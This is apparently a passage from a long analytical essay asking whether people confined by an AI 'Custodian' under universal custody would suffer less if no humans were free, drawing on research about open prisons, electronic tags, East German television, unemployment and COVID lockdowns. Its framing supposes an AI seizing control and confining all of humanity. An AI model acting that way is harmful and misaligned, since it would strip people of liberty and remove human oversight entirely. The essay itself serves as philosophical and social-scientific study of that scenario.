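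Smith and colleagues aren't sure how relative deprivation would damage health either. They argue that it should lead to illnesses linked to anger rather than to depression and anxiety. They also suggest that health may depend less on feeling deprived than on whether people succeed when they try to do something about it. Captives who could never get out would always fail at this, even if they had nobody to envy.

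For universal custody, whom people compare themselves with matters more. When people compared themselves with a member of another group, as a prisoner does with a free person, relative deprivation had a correlation of 0.31 with self-esteem and confidence in their own abilities. When they compared themselves with a member of their own group, the correlation was 0.13. For mental and physical health, the correlations were nearly the same, at 0.28 and 0.29. The figures for comparisons with another group come from six tests for each outcome, and those for comparisons within a group come from 18 tests for self-esteem and 13 for health, so they could easily change with more data. They suggest that the disappearance of free people might do more for captives' self-esteem than for their health. If some captives were treated much better than others, envy among captives could harm health as much as envy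 of the free.

Comparisons with the past may matter too. Pettigrew reports that the correlation between relative deprivation and individual behaviour, such as drinking or missing work, reached 0.31 when people had feelings about how their present compared with their own past. Captives could still make that comparison after everyone else had lost their freedom.

Smith and colleagues found 26 studies that measured both relative deprivation and income. On average, relative deprivation correlated more strongly with the outcomes (0.18) than income did (0.12). This doesn't show that comparison would hurt captives more than hardship itself, because income is a poor stand-in for liberty. Many people on low incomes can still go where they like and see whom they like, and a captive has lost much of that. Smith and colleagues also listed the things on which people compared themselves, from wages and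 housing to political power and physical appearance, but the list doesn't include liberty.

A correlation also doesn't show how much of anyone's suffering comes from comparison. It shows only how closely differences in one thing match differences in another. Suppose every man in a prison resented free people equally, and this resentment caused half of his misery. A survey inside the prison would find no correlation between resentment and misery, because the resentment wouldn't vary from man to man. A study would be more informative if it followed the same prisoners as they saw more or less of free people and recorded whether their distress changed.

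## How contact with free people affects the confined

Open prisons and electronic tags put people serving sentences in closer contact with free people than ordinary prisons do. If envy of the free causes much of the pain of confinement, these lighter punishments should be surprisingly hard to bear. Small interview studies have found some evidence of this. But most people on tags still prefer them to jail, so any pain this contact adds is usually smaller than the benefits that come with it.

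### Open prisons and electronic tags

Gilbert and De Vos (2017), in *Freedom, so close but yet so far*, argue that a less restrictive punishment can make the remaining restrictions more painful, so a punishment's harshness does not depend only on how much liberty it takes away. They drew on fieldwork in two Belgian and two Norwegian prisons and on interviews with people on electronic monitoring. They attribute the extra pain to an "ongoing confrontation with freedom". A man on an electronic tag may see his neighbours leave for the pub just as his curfew starts, whereas a man in a closed prison mostly sees other prisoners.

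Norway is a good place to look for this pain because its prison administrators regularly send about a third of prisoners to open prisons. The sociologist Victor Shammas explains in *A prison without walls* (2015) that inmates there have more autonomy, more meaningful work and more chances to take part in ordinary society. His earlier study, *The pains of freedom* (2014), draws on three months of fieldwork and interviews with 15 inmates on Norway's "Prison Island". Although the inmates ran their own cottages and could move around fairly freely, Shammas identified five "pains of freedom": confusion, anxiety and boundlessness, ambiguity, relative deprivation, and individual responsibility.

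Of these, only relative deprivation needs a standard that the inmate falls short of. The others seem to come from being half free. An inmate with few rules has to guess what the staff expect, and has only himself to blame if he guesses wrong. He might feel the same way even if every other human lived on a similar island. He could also envy people other than free Norwegians, such as an inmate who gets more home leave.

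Electronic monitoring allows even closer contact, because people serve the sentence at home. Payne and Gainey (2004), in *The Electronic Monitoring of Offenders Released from Jail or Prison*, summarise their interviews with 29 monitored people, published in 1998. These people reported some of the pains on Sykes's list, including the loss of liberty and autonomy. They also had problems that prisoners don't have. They paid a fee for the programme, some felt ashamed of the bracelet, and some had family trouble because they were always at home. They also had to watch other people do things they couldn't do.

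This last complaint is the most direct evidence for the argument's second premise, that the comparative pains need a free group. But watching others can hurt in two ways. A man on an electronic tag may resent that his wife can go out and he can't. Or he may not begrudge her the trip, but want to go out more than he did before she mentioned it. Both feelings would probably weaken if everyone in the house had to stay in.

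Some of the temptation, however, arises because the restraint is weak. Nothing stops the man on a tag from walking out of his front door, so he has to stop himself, every evening, for months. He would have to do this even if he lived alone in a forest. A closed prison spares people this effort by locking the door, and so would a Custodian that nobody could escape. Studies of tags and open prisons therefore mix the effect of seeing free people with the effect of having to restrain oneself.

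Being close to release may also add to the pain. Administrators often use open prisons and electronic tags towards the end of a sentence, when freedom starts to look feasible, which was one of Runciman's conditions for relative deprivation. An inmate with six weeks left might be more restless than one with six years left, even if both see the same number of free people.

The larger and more systematic studies report more favorable results for light punishments. *Contrasts in freedom* surveyed 1,082 prisoners in 13 prisons in England and Wales and in Norway. In both countries, prisoners in open prisons rated their experience significantly more positively than prisoners in closed ones. They described similar kinds of pain, but found them less severe and more manageable. This is compatible with Shammas's findings, since his inmates could have suffered real pains of freedom and still have been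 better off than in a closed prison.

People on tags give similar answers. Payne and Gainey report that most prefer house arrest to jail but still experience it as a punishment. In 2004 they also published a survey of 49 people whose sentences were meant to be split equally between jail, work release and monitored house arrest, so most could compare house arrest with a recent stay in jail. Respondents found house arrest neither very harsh nor very lenient, and the vast majority had no problem avoiding alcohol or having their leisure time interrupted. In an earlier article, *Understanding the Experience of House Arrest With Electronic Monitoring*, Gainey and Payne likewise found that most people didn't consider the sanction especially problematic and named advantages over jail.

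None of this isolates the effect of contact. People in open prisons also have more control over their day, and administrators may send them there because they are already coping well. We can conclude only that if seeing more of free people adds to the pain, the other features of open prisons usually make up for it. The interview studies establish that the pain exists, but they are too small to show how common it is. They also compare prisoners who see a little of free people with prisoners who see a lot, and both groups know that free people exist.

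### Watching the West from East Germany

East Germans had no legal right to emigrate, though they were less confined than prisoners. West Germans spoke the same language and had a similar culture, but were much richer and could travel. Most East Germans could see this on television every evening, because West German broadcasts reached most of the country. Hills and distance kept the signal out of most of the Dresden district in the southeast, which became known as the "valley of the clueless". If watching better-off people makes confined people miserable, people there should have been happier than other East Germans.

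Many political scientists similarly believed that West German television had undermined support for the communist government, partly by leading East Germans to keep comparing their living standards with those in the West. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, pointed out that nobody had tested this properly, then tested it using a survey that the East German government had kept secret.

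East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research questioned 3,564 people in eight districts between November 1988 and February 1989, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. Most were teenagers and young adults, and the average age was 23. To persuade people that their answers were anonymous, the institute handed out unmarked questionnaires to whole groups and collected them in a sealed urn. Outside the Dresden district, 65 percent of respondents watched West German television daily and 2 percent never did. In the Dresden district, 5 percent watched daily and 64 percent never did.

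Comparing viewers with non-viewers would be misleading, because people choose what to watch. Someone who already disliked the government might tune in to Western channels for that reason, and television would then seem to have caused an attitude that it only attracted. Kern and Hainmueller got around this with an instrumental variable, which is something that changes whether people receive a treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. Theirs was whether someone lived outside the Dresden district. The basic calculation has three steps:

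1. Find how much the average answer outside the Dresden district differs from the average answer inside it.
2. Find how much larger the share of viewers is outside the district.
3. Divide the first number by the second.

Suppose the average answer was 0.12 points higher outside the district, and that living outside it caused 60 percent of people to watch television. If television caused the whole gap, it must have raised those people's answers by 0.12 ÷ 0.6, or 0.2 points. The result applies only to people whose viewing depended on where they lived, whom Kern and Hainmueller put at 62 percent of the sample. It excludes people who would have watched anywhere, perhaps by putting an aerial on a hill, and people who would never have watched.

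The method would fail if the Dresden district differed from the others in another way that affected people's attitudes. Kern and Hainmueller compared the districts on 24 social and economic characteristics, from housing space to crime, and found no sign that Dresden was fundamentally different. Its residents had also voted much like other East Germans in the 1946 state elections, before television was available. Keen viewers could have biased the comparison by moving away, but East Germans moved across a county border only about once every 64 years on average.

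The results were the opposite of what most political scientists had expected. The table gives Kern and Hainmueller's estimates, adjusted for age, occupation, income and other personal characteristics. About 1,150 of the respondents answered the last two questions.

| What the survey asked about | Answer scale | Effect of watching West German television |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the Marxist-Leninist worldview | 1 to 4 | +0.20 |
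| Attachment to East Germany | 1 to 4 | +0.26 |
| Whether the exercise of political power matched one's own views | 1 to 4 | +0.19 |
| Satisfaction with options for recreation | 1 to 5 | +0.40 |
| Attachment to West Germany | 1 to 5 | −0.17 (could be chance) |

An effect of 0.26 is roughly equivalent to one viewer in four moving up by a single answer, for instance from "largely agree" to "fully agree". Kern and Hainmueller put the increase in support for the government at between 11 and 15 percent. A simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers would not have shown this increase, because the two groups gave almost the same answers.

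Kern and Hainmueller sum this up by saying that viewers were "more satisfied with life in East Germany". That goes a little beyond their measures, which covered politics, attachment and leisure but not satisfaction with life as a whole.

Kern and Hainmueller considered two explanations. West German television also reported on crime, drug abuse and unemployment, so it might have convinced East Germans that life in the West was not so enviable. The small fall in attachment to West Germany is only weak evidence for this. They preferred the second explanation, that East Germans watched for entertainment because there was little else to do in the evening, and that a few hours of Western films and shows made life more bearable and the government more tolerable.

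Applications to leave the country followed the same pattern. In 1988, people in the Dresden district filed 16.4 new applications for exit visas per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average for the eight districts. A few counties in the Dresden district had full or partial reception of the signal. Between 1985 and 1988, they averaged 2.82 applications per 1,000 residents a year, compared with 6.03 in the counties without reception, though the comparison included only 16 counties. Reception was not the only influence, because East Berlin had excellent reception and the second-highest rate of the eight districts, at 11.8.

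Officials in the town of Weissenberg, where residents had put up an illegal satellite dish, told the authorities that people were "much more content" since it arrived and had withdrawn all their exit applications. The officials were pleading to keep the dish, so they had a reason to exaggerate. But the national leadership seems to have found such reports convincing, and in August 1988 it lifted most restrictions on private dishes.

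Seeing a freer society on television also doesn't seem to have made East Germans more rebellious. In 2011 Kern compared counties that had West German television with similar ones that lacked it. According to The Monkey Cage (2011), a political science blog, he found no support for the common view that the broadcasts helped the protests of 1989 spread.

### How people can want more and mind less

The same survey also contains evidence that seems to support the argument much better. In *Der Einfluss des Fernsehkonsums auf unsere Präferenzen* ("The influence of television consumption on our preferences"), Hyll and Schneider (2013) studied how much people wanted money and goods. One question, for example, was how important it was to acquire substantial property such as a house, land or an expensive car. They estimated that someone who never watched West German television had a 9 percent chance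 of having high consumption aspirations, compared with 14 percent for someone who watched it daily.

Western programmes were full of luxury and advertising, while East German television had carried no advertisements since 1975. Hyll and Schneider think viewers began comparing themselves with the wealthy characters in films and series as well as with relatives and colleagues. They checked surveys from the early 1970s, when fewer people watched Western channels, and found no difference between the regions in how much income people wanted. This makes it less likely that people in Dresden had always wanted less.

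Hyll and Schneider worry that television makes people less happy. In the theory they use, satisfaction is the difference between what people have and what they want, so it falls if wants grow and possessions don't. But they measured only what people wanted, not how satisfied they were, so the effect on happiness is an inference.

The two findings are easier to reconcile if we count entertainment among the things people have. Western television made East Germans want more, which by itself would make them less satisfied, but it also gave them something they enjoyed nearly every day. If the enjoyment had the larger effect, viewers could want a better car and still be more content than people in Dresden. The two effects may also have been felt by different people. Aspirations rose in about five people in a hundred, who might have become less satisfied while many others became slightly more satisfied.

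The two studies also did not measure resentment, which relative deprivation requires. A young man in Leipzig could dream of a Porsche without feeling that anyone had cheated him of it.

The new wants may not have been very deep. In *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, Bursztyn and Cantoni studied what East Germans bought after reunification in 1990, when they could finally get Western goods. People from areas that had received Western television spent more on the types of product it had advertised most, with 1.5 percent more spending for each extra minute of daily advertising during the 1980s. But Bursztyn and Cantoni found no significant difference in total spending or saving, and the differences in what people bought had disappeared by 1998. Spending is an imperfect measure of desire, since people can't spend much more than they earn. Western channels also reached Dresden in 1990, which gave its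 residents a chance to catch up.

Research inside West Germany gives some support to the idea that entertainment hid the pain of comparison. In the late 1980s, a few transmitters happened to have spare frequencies for the new commercial channels, so some West Germans could watch them with an ordinary aerial and others couldn't. In *Television, health, and happiness*, Chadi and Hoffmann used repeated surveys of the same people to estimate the effects of the extra viewing that the new channels led to. Life satisfaction rose and health didn't suffer. These viewers were already free, so they weren't comparing themselves with people who had more liberty. If television makes people happier in general, it presumably did so in East Germany too, and that benefit could have hidden a good deal of envy in Kern and Hainmueller's estimates, which measure only the net effect.

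The results might also differ for people who had only just lost their freedom. Outside the Dresden district, most of those surveyed had been able to watch Western channels for at least 15 years, and many had grown up with them. People who have seen richer people on television since childhood may be more used to the contrast than new prisoners, who until recently lived like their visitors.

These studies are hard to apply to universal custody for a more basic reason. People in Dresden couldn't watch Western television, but they knew the West was there, and more of them applied to leave than anywhere else in the survey. So a confined population can want very much to join a free one that it hardly ever sees. Captives under universal custody would differ from both the East Germans who could watch and those who couldn't, because there would be no free society to join. The studies compared people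 who saw more of a free society with people who saw less, so they aren't evidence of what would happen if that society ceased to exist.

### What free people give the confined

West Germans made life in East Germany more pleasant without particularly trying to. Free people help prisoners much more directly. If no humans were free, the effect on captives would depend on how much of this help other captives or the Custodian could replace.

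A Custodian could easily replace television by showing the captives every film humans had ever made, and perhaps by producing new ones. The East German evidence suggests that many captives would enjoy films about free people, even though they might find them painful to watch.

It is harder to assess whether confining everyone would give people more or less company. A couple who shared a house in custody would no longer be limited to an hour's visit every fortnight. But if the Custodian housed them in different places and refused to move either, they would never meet, whereas in an ordinary prison system the free partner could visit.

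Practical help would suffer more. The people in Payne and Gainey's 2004 survey lived in households averaging 3.7 members. When one member is electronically tagged, the others can shop, earn money and run errands, so he benefits from the freedom he envies. A well-supplied captive wouldn't need errands, but free people also help prisoners in ways the institution would rather they didn't, such as suing it or telling a newspaper about it. Fellow captives could complain only to the Custodian.

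Free people can also restore some of the respect that a prison sentence takes away. Payne and Gainey quote an earlier paper they wrote with a third colleague, which suggests that moving people from jail to an electronic tag "affords offenders respect by trusting them with early release into the community". Free people's trust can thus help a prisoner recover from the hurt their contempt causes. Captives who had committed no crime would have less disgrace to recover from, so they would need this trust less.

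Gilbert and De Vos found a similar mixture of harm and benefit, and argue that a lighter restriction can hurt more but still helps people return to society. A man kept at home with an ankle tag may be miserable watching his neighbours go out, but he already lives where he will be free in three months, so he can find a job there and get used to his family again. Under universal custody he would not have to watch others go out, but he would also have no free life to prepare for.

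The hope of getting out may be the most valuable thing a free society gives confined people. East Germans who applied for exit visas risked losing their jobs and passports, and some faced prosecution. Thousands applied anyway, a sign of how much they valued even a poor chance of leaving. They had that chance only because there was another country to go to.

Prisoners' hope can also vary while the free society outside stays the same. In *The deprivation of certitude, legitimacy and hope*, Warr counts hope among the things that foreign nationals lose in prison in England and Wales. They numbered 10,481, or 12 percent of all prisoners, at the end of March 2015. A British prisoner and a foreign one may live on the same wing and see the same free people on television, but the foreign one may face deportation when his sentence ends. If he suffers more because of that, the cause is what he expects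 to happen to him and has little to do with how many free people there are to envy.

A prisoner in an ordinary country can hope that a court will overturn his conviction, that a new government will shorten sentences, or that a campaign will make his case famous. All of these depend on free people who have some power over his jailers. Under universal custody, nobody could put that kind of pressure on the Custodian. Captives could still hope that it would change its mind and let everyone go, or that they would find a way to overpower it, since neither requires any human to be free already. But those who wanted to leave peacefully could hope only for the Custodian's goodwill.

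Removing free humans would therefore take away a comfort along with a comparison, but captives could still be better off without them. Suppose a prisoner suffers 10 units of pain from comparison and stigma, 7 from just knowing that free people exist and 3 from regular contact with them. Suppose also that free people relieve 5 units of his other suffering through visits, help and hope. If the prison cut off all contact, he would be spared 3 units of pain but lose up to 5 units of relief, so he could well end up worse off. If nobody were free, he would be spared all 10 and lose the same 5, leaving him better off, provided nothing else replaced free people as a source of envy or shame.

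These numbers are invented, and if the prisoner's comparative pain totalled only 4 units, universal custody would be worse for him. The studies of open prisons, tags and television mainly provide evidence about the 3 units that come from contact, which seem to be real but modest. They provide much less evidence about the 7 units that come from knowing that other people are free, and the argument depends mostly on those 7.

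## Evidence from hardship that nearly everyone shares

Researchers can't test what happens when nobody is free, but they can study misfortunes that are rare in some places and common in others. Someone who loses his job in a boom town may be the only person on his street without work, while in a depressed town he may be one of many. If comparison and disgrace cause much of the pain of unemployment, losing a job should hurt less in the depressed town. The evidence is mixed, and most of the studies that support this idea show the effect more clearly for men than for women. It is harder to learn about comparison from the lockdowns of 2020, even though they look like a closer parallel because governments confined whole populations at once.

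### Being out of work where many others are

In *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, Clark (2003) used seven waves of a British household survey that followed the same people during the 1990s. He measured their well-being with the General Health Questionnaire, which has twelve questions about symptoms of distress. He then looked at unemployment among others in their region and household, and at whether their partner was unemployed. Where more of these others were unemployed, people with jobs often had lower well-being, but people without jobs had higher well-being.

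This relationship was far stronger for men. Oesch and Lipps, in *Does Unemployment Hurt Less if There is More of it Around?*, interpret Clark's regional result as showing that higher regional unemployment made no difference to unemployed women and only possibly helped unemployed men of prime working age.

Howley and Knight (2021), in *Staying Down with the Joneses*, give a clearer idea of the size of the effect. They followed people in England from 2009 to 2018, matched each one to a neighbourhood of about 1,500 residents, and measured well-being on a scale from 0 to 36. Unemployed people scored 1.86 points below employed people in neighbourhoods where 4 percent of working-age people were involuntarily out of work, the lowest rate in the data. The gap was only 0.52 points where the rate was 56 percent, the highest. These rates include people who couldn't work because of sickness, disability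 or caring duties. The effect was again clear for men, but the estimate for women was about half as large and could be due to chance. Howley and Knight think the effect is larger for men because unemployment still carries more stigma for them.

But the gap can also shrink because people with jobs feel worse. Howley and Knight's estimates imply that unemployed people's scores were about 0.6 points higher in the neighbourhoods with the highest rates than in those with the lowest. Employed people's scores were about 0.7 points lower, although the difference for employed people could be due to chance. So about half of the narrowing did nothing for the unemployed. Similarly, prisoners would gain nothing if free people became more miserable.

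Extending the trend to a place where nobody has a job would also be a mistake. If the trend continued in a straight line, the gap would close when about 78 percent of the neighbourhood was out of work, and beyond that unemployed people would be happier than employed ones. Nobody has observed such a neighbourhood. Even at 56 percent, residents presumably knew some people with jobs and were aware that most of the country had them.

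### Replications and failures

Clark, Knabe and Rätzel (2008), in *Unemployment as a social norm in Germany*, found a similar pattern in a German survey that measured life satisfaction from 0 to 10 between 1984 and 2006. In a simple comparison of German states, the gap in life satisfaction between employed and unemployed men narrowed by 0.03 points for each extra percentage point of unemployment. At that rate, the gap would be about 1.8 points where unemployment was 5 percent and 1.3 points where it was 20 percent.

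The support was weaker once they adjusted for income, family status and other characteristics. One of their two methods found an effect for men that was significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply. By that method, higher regional unemployment still made unemployed men less satisfied, but it affected them less than employed men. It did not affect unemployed women any less than employed women.

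Oesch and Lipps used the same German survey, extended the data to 2010 and added Swiss data. They studied people who had jobs when first surveyed, and recorded 8,310 moves into unemployment in Germany and 330 in Switzerland. Becoming unemployed hurt just as much when regional unemployment was high as when it was low. The pain didn't wear off with time, and people who had been unemployed before didn't find it any easier.

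The strongest evidence against Clark's result is Hajdu and Hajdu's *Does the unemployment rate moderate the well-being disadvantage of the unemployed?* (2020). They analysed answers from 130,264 people in 19 European countries between 2002 and 2017. Unemployed people were almost a full point less satisfied with life than employed people, on a scale from 0 to 10. The gap was about 0.26 points wider when regional unemployment was ten percentage points higher. They found no clear effect for happiness, which they measured with a separate question.

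Part of the disagreement comes from statistical method. Unemployment may hurt more in some regions than in others for unrelated reasons, such as stingier benefits. Hajdu and Hajdu allowed for these differences. When they instead used the usual method, which doesn't, their happiness data appeared to support Clark. But they interviewed different people in each wave, so unlike Clark they couldn't see how the same person changed after losing a job.

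The results may also conflict because widespread unemployment could reduce shame while making jobs harder to find. In Hajdu and Hajdu's data, higher unemployment made life worse for unemployed people who were looking for work, but had almost no effect on those who weren't. Poor job prospects could explain this difference, but so could chance. Howley and Knight found less relief among people under 45 than among older people, and suggest that younger people may take their neighbours' jobs as a sign that they could get one too.

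Universal custody would take both effects to the extreme, because a captive would have no free neighbour to feel inferior to and no example of anyone getting out. We can't tell from unemployment which effect would be larger, but leaving unemployment seems to help. *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, a review of 38 longitudinal studies, found that people's symptoms tended to ease when they found work again, though it rated the evidence as low-certainty.

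### Selection and blame

Unemployed people may seem better off in a slump simply because different people are unemployed. When jobs are plentiful, people with poor health or little education may make up much of the unemployed. In a slump, employers also lay off healthy and skilled workers, so the average unemployed person is better off even if unemployment harms each person just as much. Heggebø and Elstad (2018), in *Is it Easier to Be Unemployed*, compared people's ratings of their own health in 25 European countries from 2010 to 2013. They found a weak tendency for unemployment to do less harm where it was common, and concluded that this change in who was unemployed was an important explanation.

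A survey of captives would have the same problem. Many prisoners were poor or ill before they were arrested. If a Custodian confined everyone, the average captive would probably be healthier than the average prisoner today, and might report less distress for that reason alone. The argument holds only if the same prisoner would feel better when everyone else is locked up too.

Clark followed the same individuals over time, as did Howley and Knight, which removes stable differences such as a gloomy temperament. It doesn't remove differences in how well people cope with losing a job, and a slump may put more people who cope well out of work. There may also be a bias in the other direction. Clark found that the people whose well-being fell most when they became unemployed were less likely to remain unemployed. They can presumably find work more easily where jobs are plentiful, so the unemployed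 in a depressed region may include more of the people who mind unemployment most.

A similar pattern appears in death rates, which don't depend on how people describe their feelings. *Employment status and mortality*, a study of Belgium from 2001 to 2011, found that unemployment was associated with a smaller increase in deaths in regions where it was common. Unlike in Clark's study, this held for women as well as men. But selection could explain some of this pattern too, as noted in the study.

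If sharing unemployment does make it hurt less, though, the reason might be blame much more than envy. A man who loses his job when the local steelworks closes can blame the closure. If he is the only person on his street without work, he and his neighbours may think it is his own fault. Clark and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Cohn, who found that unemployed people were less satisfied with themselves when they had no external cause to blame.

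Captives of an AI, like the innocent man confined for an infection, would have little reason to blame themselves, whether or not other people were free. So if shared unemployment hurts less mainly because people stop blaming themselves, that effect is poor evidence that captives would be better off if no one else were free.

The unemployment rate is also a poor measure of how much people look down on the unemployed. *The Social Norm to Work and the Well-Being* points out that communities don't necessarily base their norms on what most people do. Hajdu and Hajdu cite research in which the belief that people ought to work was stronger where unemployment was higher. People may value something more when they rarely see it, and captives might value freedom more for the same reason.

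Studies that measured the norm directly have supported the idea of a social penalty more consistently. Stutzer and Lalive used Swiss votes on unemployment benefits to measure how strongly communities believed that people should work. Unemployed people were less satisfied with life where that belief was stronger. This supports the claim that other people's disapproval hurts, but suggests that disapproval depends on what people believe and not just on how many of them have jobs.

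### What happened in the lockdowns

In 2020, governments in many countries told people to stay at home to slow the spread of COVID-19. No other event has come as close to confining most of humanity. *Mental Health Among Spanish Adults During the COVID-19 Pandemic* quotes a definition of lockdown as a temporary, mandatory measure that applies to a general population without distinction. In practice, the rules differed, and Japan's weren't mandatory.

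If confinement were terrible even when everyone shared it, lockdowns should have caused a large rise in distress. In *The Impact of Government Lockdowns on the Mental Health*, Okazaki, Tsujimoto and colleagues (2025) reviewed 42 studies that compared lockdown with no lockdown. The table gives their combined estimates for the first 12 months. The first three rows are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from each other. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small.

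| Outcome | Studies combined | Estimated effect of lockdown | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 8 | 0.00 | −0.08 to 0.09 |
| Anxiety | 5 | 0.08 | −0.10 to 0.26 |
| Alcohol use | 5 | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| Insomnia | 2 | 1.28 points worse | 0.62 to 1.94 |
| Post-traumatic stress | 1 | 0.18 points worse | 0.08 to 0.28 |

On average, lockdowns may have had little or no effect on depression and anxiety, though people seem to have slept worse. Okazaki and colleagues rated the certainty of all this evidence as very low. Only two studies reported on suicide, and both were so likely to be biased that Okazaki and colleagues didn't combine them.

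Other researchers describe the effects as much worse. *Understanding the effect of stay-at-home orders on psychological distress*, an Australian study, describes the effects found in earlier research as overwhelmingly negative. Dhensa-Kahlon, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *The mental health impact of repeated COVID-19 enforced lockdowns in England*, also cite research showing that the first lockdowns increased distress. *One-year post lockdown trajectories of mental health* followed 534 French adults over 50 and found that fewer had poor mental health one month and six months after the first lockdown than during it. The improvement had stopped by 12 months, probably because France had brought back strict measures.

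Some of this disagreement may arise because researchers compared lockdown with different periods. The before-and-after studies that Okazaki and colleagues accepted used the period immediately before lockdown, when many people were already afraid of the virus. A comparison with 2019 would also include the effects of that fear, bereavement and anything else that changed. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on long-term trends in youth depression* reviewed nine studies that compared young people before and during the pandemic. Five found that symptoms increased more than expected from earlier trends, but such studies can't isolate the effect of staying at home.

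Even a reliable finding of no effect would not confirm the argument. People may have coped because everyone else was stuck at home too, or because a few weeks at home isn't that bad. To tell which, researchers would need to know how people feel when they are confined while most others are free.

Quarantine comes closer to that, because it separates people who may have been exposed to a disease while others carry on as normal. Okazaki and colleagues cite an earlier review that found quarantine can harm mental health. If it does more harm than lockdown, that might be because quarantined people can see that others are free. But they also have more reason to fear that they are infected, and they may be isolated more strictly. Okazaki and colleagues warn that the two measures also differ in scale, duration and whom they affect.

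Li, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health among Chinese university students during COVID-19*, offer a more useful comparison. They surveyed 188 students ten times over 28 months, beginning just before the pandemic. Students reported more distress when locked down at university than at home, by 0.35 to 0.48 standard deviations. On campus they were presumably surrounded by others in the same situation, but this evidently didn't make up for being away from home. The sample was small and mostly female, but the result suggests that where and how people are confined can matter a good deal even when many others are confined too.

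None of these findings directly shows whether people took comfort in others being confined. The outcomes that Okazaki and colleagues reviewed were symptoms and substance use. A better study would have asked people whom they compared themselves with and whether those comparisons made them feel better or worse.

Lockdown also differed from universal custody in ways that could have made it either easier or harder to bear.

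| Feature of the 2020 lockdowns | Probable effect on distress, compared with universal custody |
|---|---|
| They were short, and people expected them to end | Less distress |
| Most people stayed in their own homes | Less distress |
| People were afraid of a disease, and some were grieving | More distress |
| Many people lost work or schooling | More distress |
| Some people had gardens and others had crowded flats | More distress, if it caused envy |
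| Other humans imposed them | Unclear: people could resent their politicians, but could also vote them out |

The most important difference is probably that people expected lockdown to end. Someone who spends April indoors can plan a holiday for September. If he learned in May that nobody would ever go outside again, his flat and neighbours would be the same, but it would be little comfort that the neighbours were staying in too.

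### Company and solidarity

Sharing a hardship also gives people company and a reason to help each other. Clark and colleagues cite research by Kessler and others, who found that unemployed people made social contacts more easily when others nearby were also unemployed. The Belgian mortality study suggests that they may also get more support and understanding. None of this requires a common enemy, since two neighbours who have both lost their jobs can spend time together during the day without being angry at anyone.

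Prisoners already live among people who can't leave either. Howley and Knight believe that sharing a hardship helps mostly when neighbours share it. If they are right, confining several billion strangers elsewhere would give prisoners little further relief.

A prisoner's family might be an exception. Clark and colleagues report that unemployed British men had higher well-being when someone else in their household was also unemployed. A prisoner's partner is usually free, and he might feel less inferior to her if she were confined too. He might also be horrified to see someone he loves locked up. In Clark's study, other people's unemployment often lowered the well-being of people who had jobs, so a hardship can hurt people who only see it happen to someone close to them.

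Solidarity can also mean standing together against somebody. Unemployed people often have no single opponent, since nobody decides to cause a recession. Captives would have one in the Custodian, and shared anger at it might make them feel more united than unemployed people do.

But ordinary prisoners also have opponents, namely their guards and the free public that has rejected them. Shared rejection can bring prisoners closer together, so if no humans were free, captives might lose some of that closeness along with the public's contempt. The Custodian could replace the public as an opponent, but it could also weaken solidarity, for instance by offering privileges to captives who cooperate.

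Solidarity against a Custodian might not last if captives could never win. At first, planning an escape together might give them a purpose, but after thirty years of failure the plans might only remind them that they were trapped. Oesch and Lipps cite the 1933 study of Marienthal, an Austrian village hit by mass unemployment, in which Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel suggested that such a crisis devastates a community more when it affects more people and lasts longer. But the villagers were poor as well as out of work, and well-supplied captives would not be poor, so we can't infer from Marienthal how they would feel after thirty years.

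Friendship might last longer than resistance because it doesn't depend on winning. Two captives could play chess every evening long after they had stopped talking about escape. But people in trouble often become close by giving each other help they really need, such as lending money, sharing food or looking after a sick child. A Custodian that met all these needs would leave captives with fewer ways to be useful to one another. They could still teach, entertain and console each other, and perhaps that would be enough to bring them close.

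## Whether stigma can exist when everyone is confined

Free people have more than prisoners, and many also look down on them. They can refuse an ex-prisoner a job or a flat because of his record. If all humans were confined, captives could hardly look down on each other just for being captives. But the Custodian might look down on all of them, or treat them as though it did, and they might go on looking down on themselves.

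### What makes a mark a stigma

Goffman's *Stigma* describes three kinds of stigma. The first is physical deformity. The second is what he called blemishes of character, which people infer from a known record of, for example, imprisonment, addiction, mental disorder or unemployment. The third is the "tribal" stigma of race, nation and religion, which he said can pass down through families and affect every member equally.

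For Goffman, a stigma is a gap between what people expect someone to be and what he turns out to be, so whether an attribute is disgraceful depends on their expectations. He quoted a professional criminal who used to look over his shoulder before entering a public library, in case anyone who knew him was watching. A middle-class boy would have no reason to hide the same visit. If everyone were confined for long enough, people might stop expecting a human to be free, and confinement would then no longer be a stigma.

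Link and Phelan, in *On Stigma and its Public Health Implications*, set stricter conditions. By their definition, stigma exists when people label a difference, connect it with a negative stereotype, separate "us" from "them", and make the labelled people lose status and suffer discrimination. The people doing this must also have enough power for it to have serious consequences. In their example, psychiatric patients label some of their clinicians "pill pushers", stereotype them as cold and arrogant, and avoid them. Link and Phelan don't count these clinicians as stigmatised, because they keep their jobs, salaries and reputations.

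### What the Custodian could supply

People ignore most of the differences between them, such as hairy ears or the colour of someone's car. The differences they do pick out are traits that only some people have. If every human were confined, confinement would distinguish captives from the Custodian but not from each other, and most captives would probably describe that distinction as the difference between people and machines.

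A label also needs a stereotype to go with it. In 1987, Link and colleagues gave people a description of a man and told half of them that he was a former mental patient and the other half that he was a former back-pain patient. People who believed that mental patients were dangerous tended to reject the man, but only if they had been told he was a former mental patient. So a label can cause rejection by calling up a belief that people already hold. Captives would remember what they used to believe about prisoners, but they would find it hard to believe that eight billion people, including their own relatives, were dangerous criminals. The Custodian, however, would need some reason for confining everyone, and many possible reasons are unflattering. It might believe, for example, that humans are reckless or can't look after themselves.

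The separation between "us" and "them" would be sharper than in any human society. Link and Phelan point out that people say someone "has" cancer or the flu but "is" a schizophrenic, as if the illness made him a different type of person. A prison officer is the same type of creature as a prisoner and could end up in a cell himself, but an AI captor couldn't become a human captive. However, everyone a captive had ever loved would be a captive too, which is rarely true for a convict.

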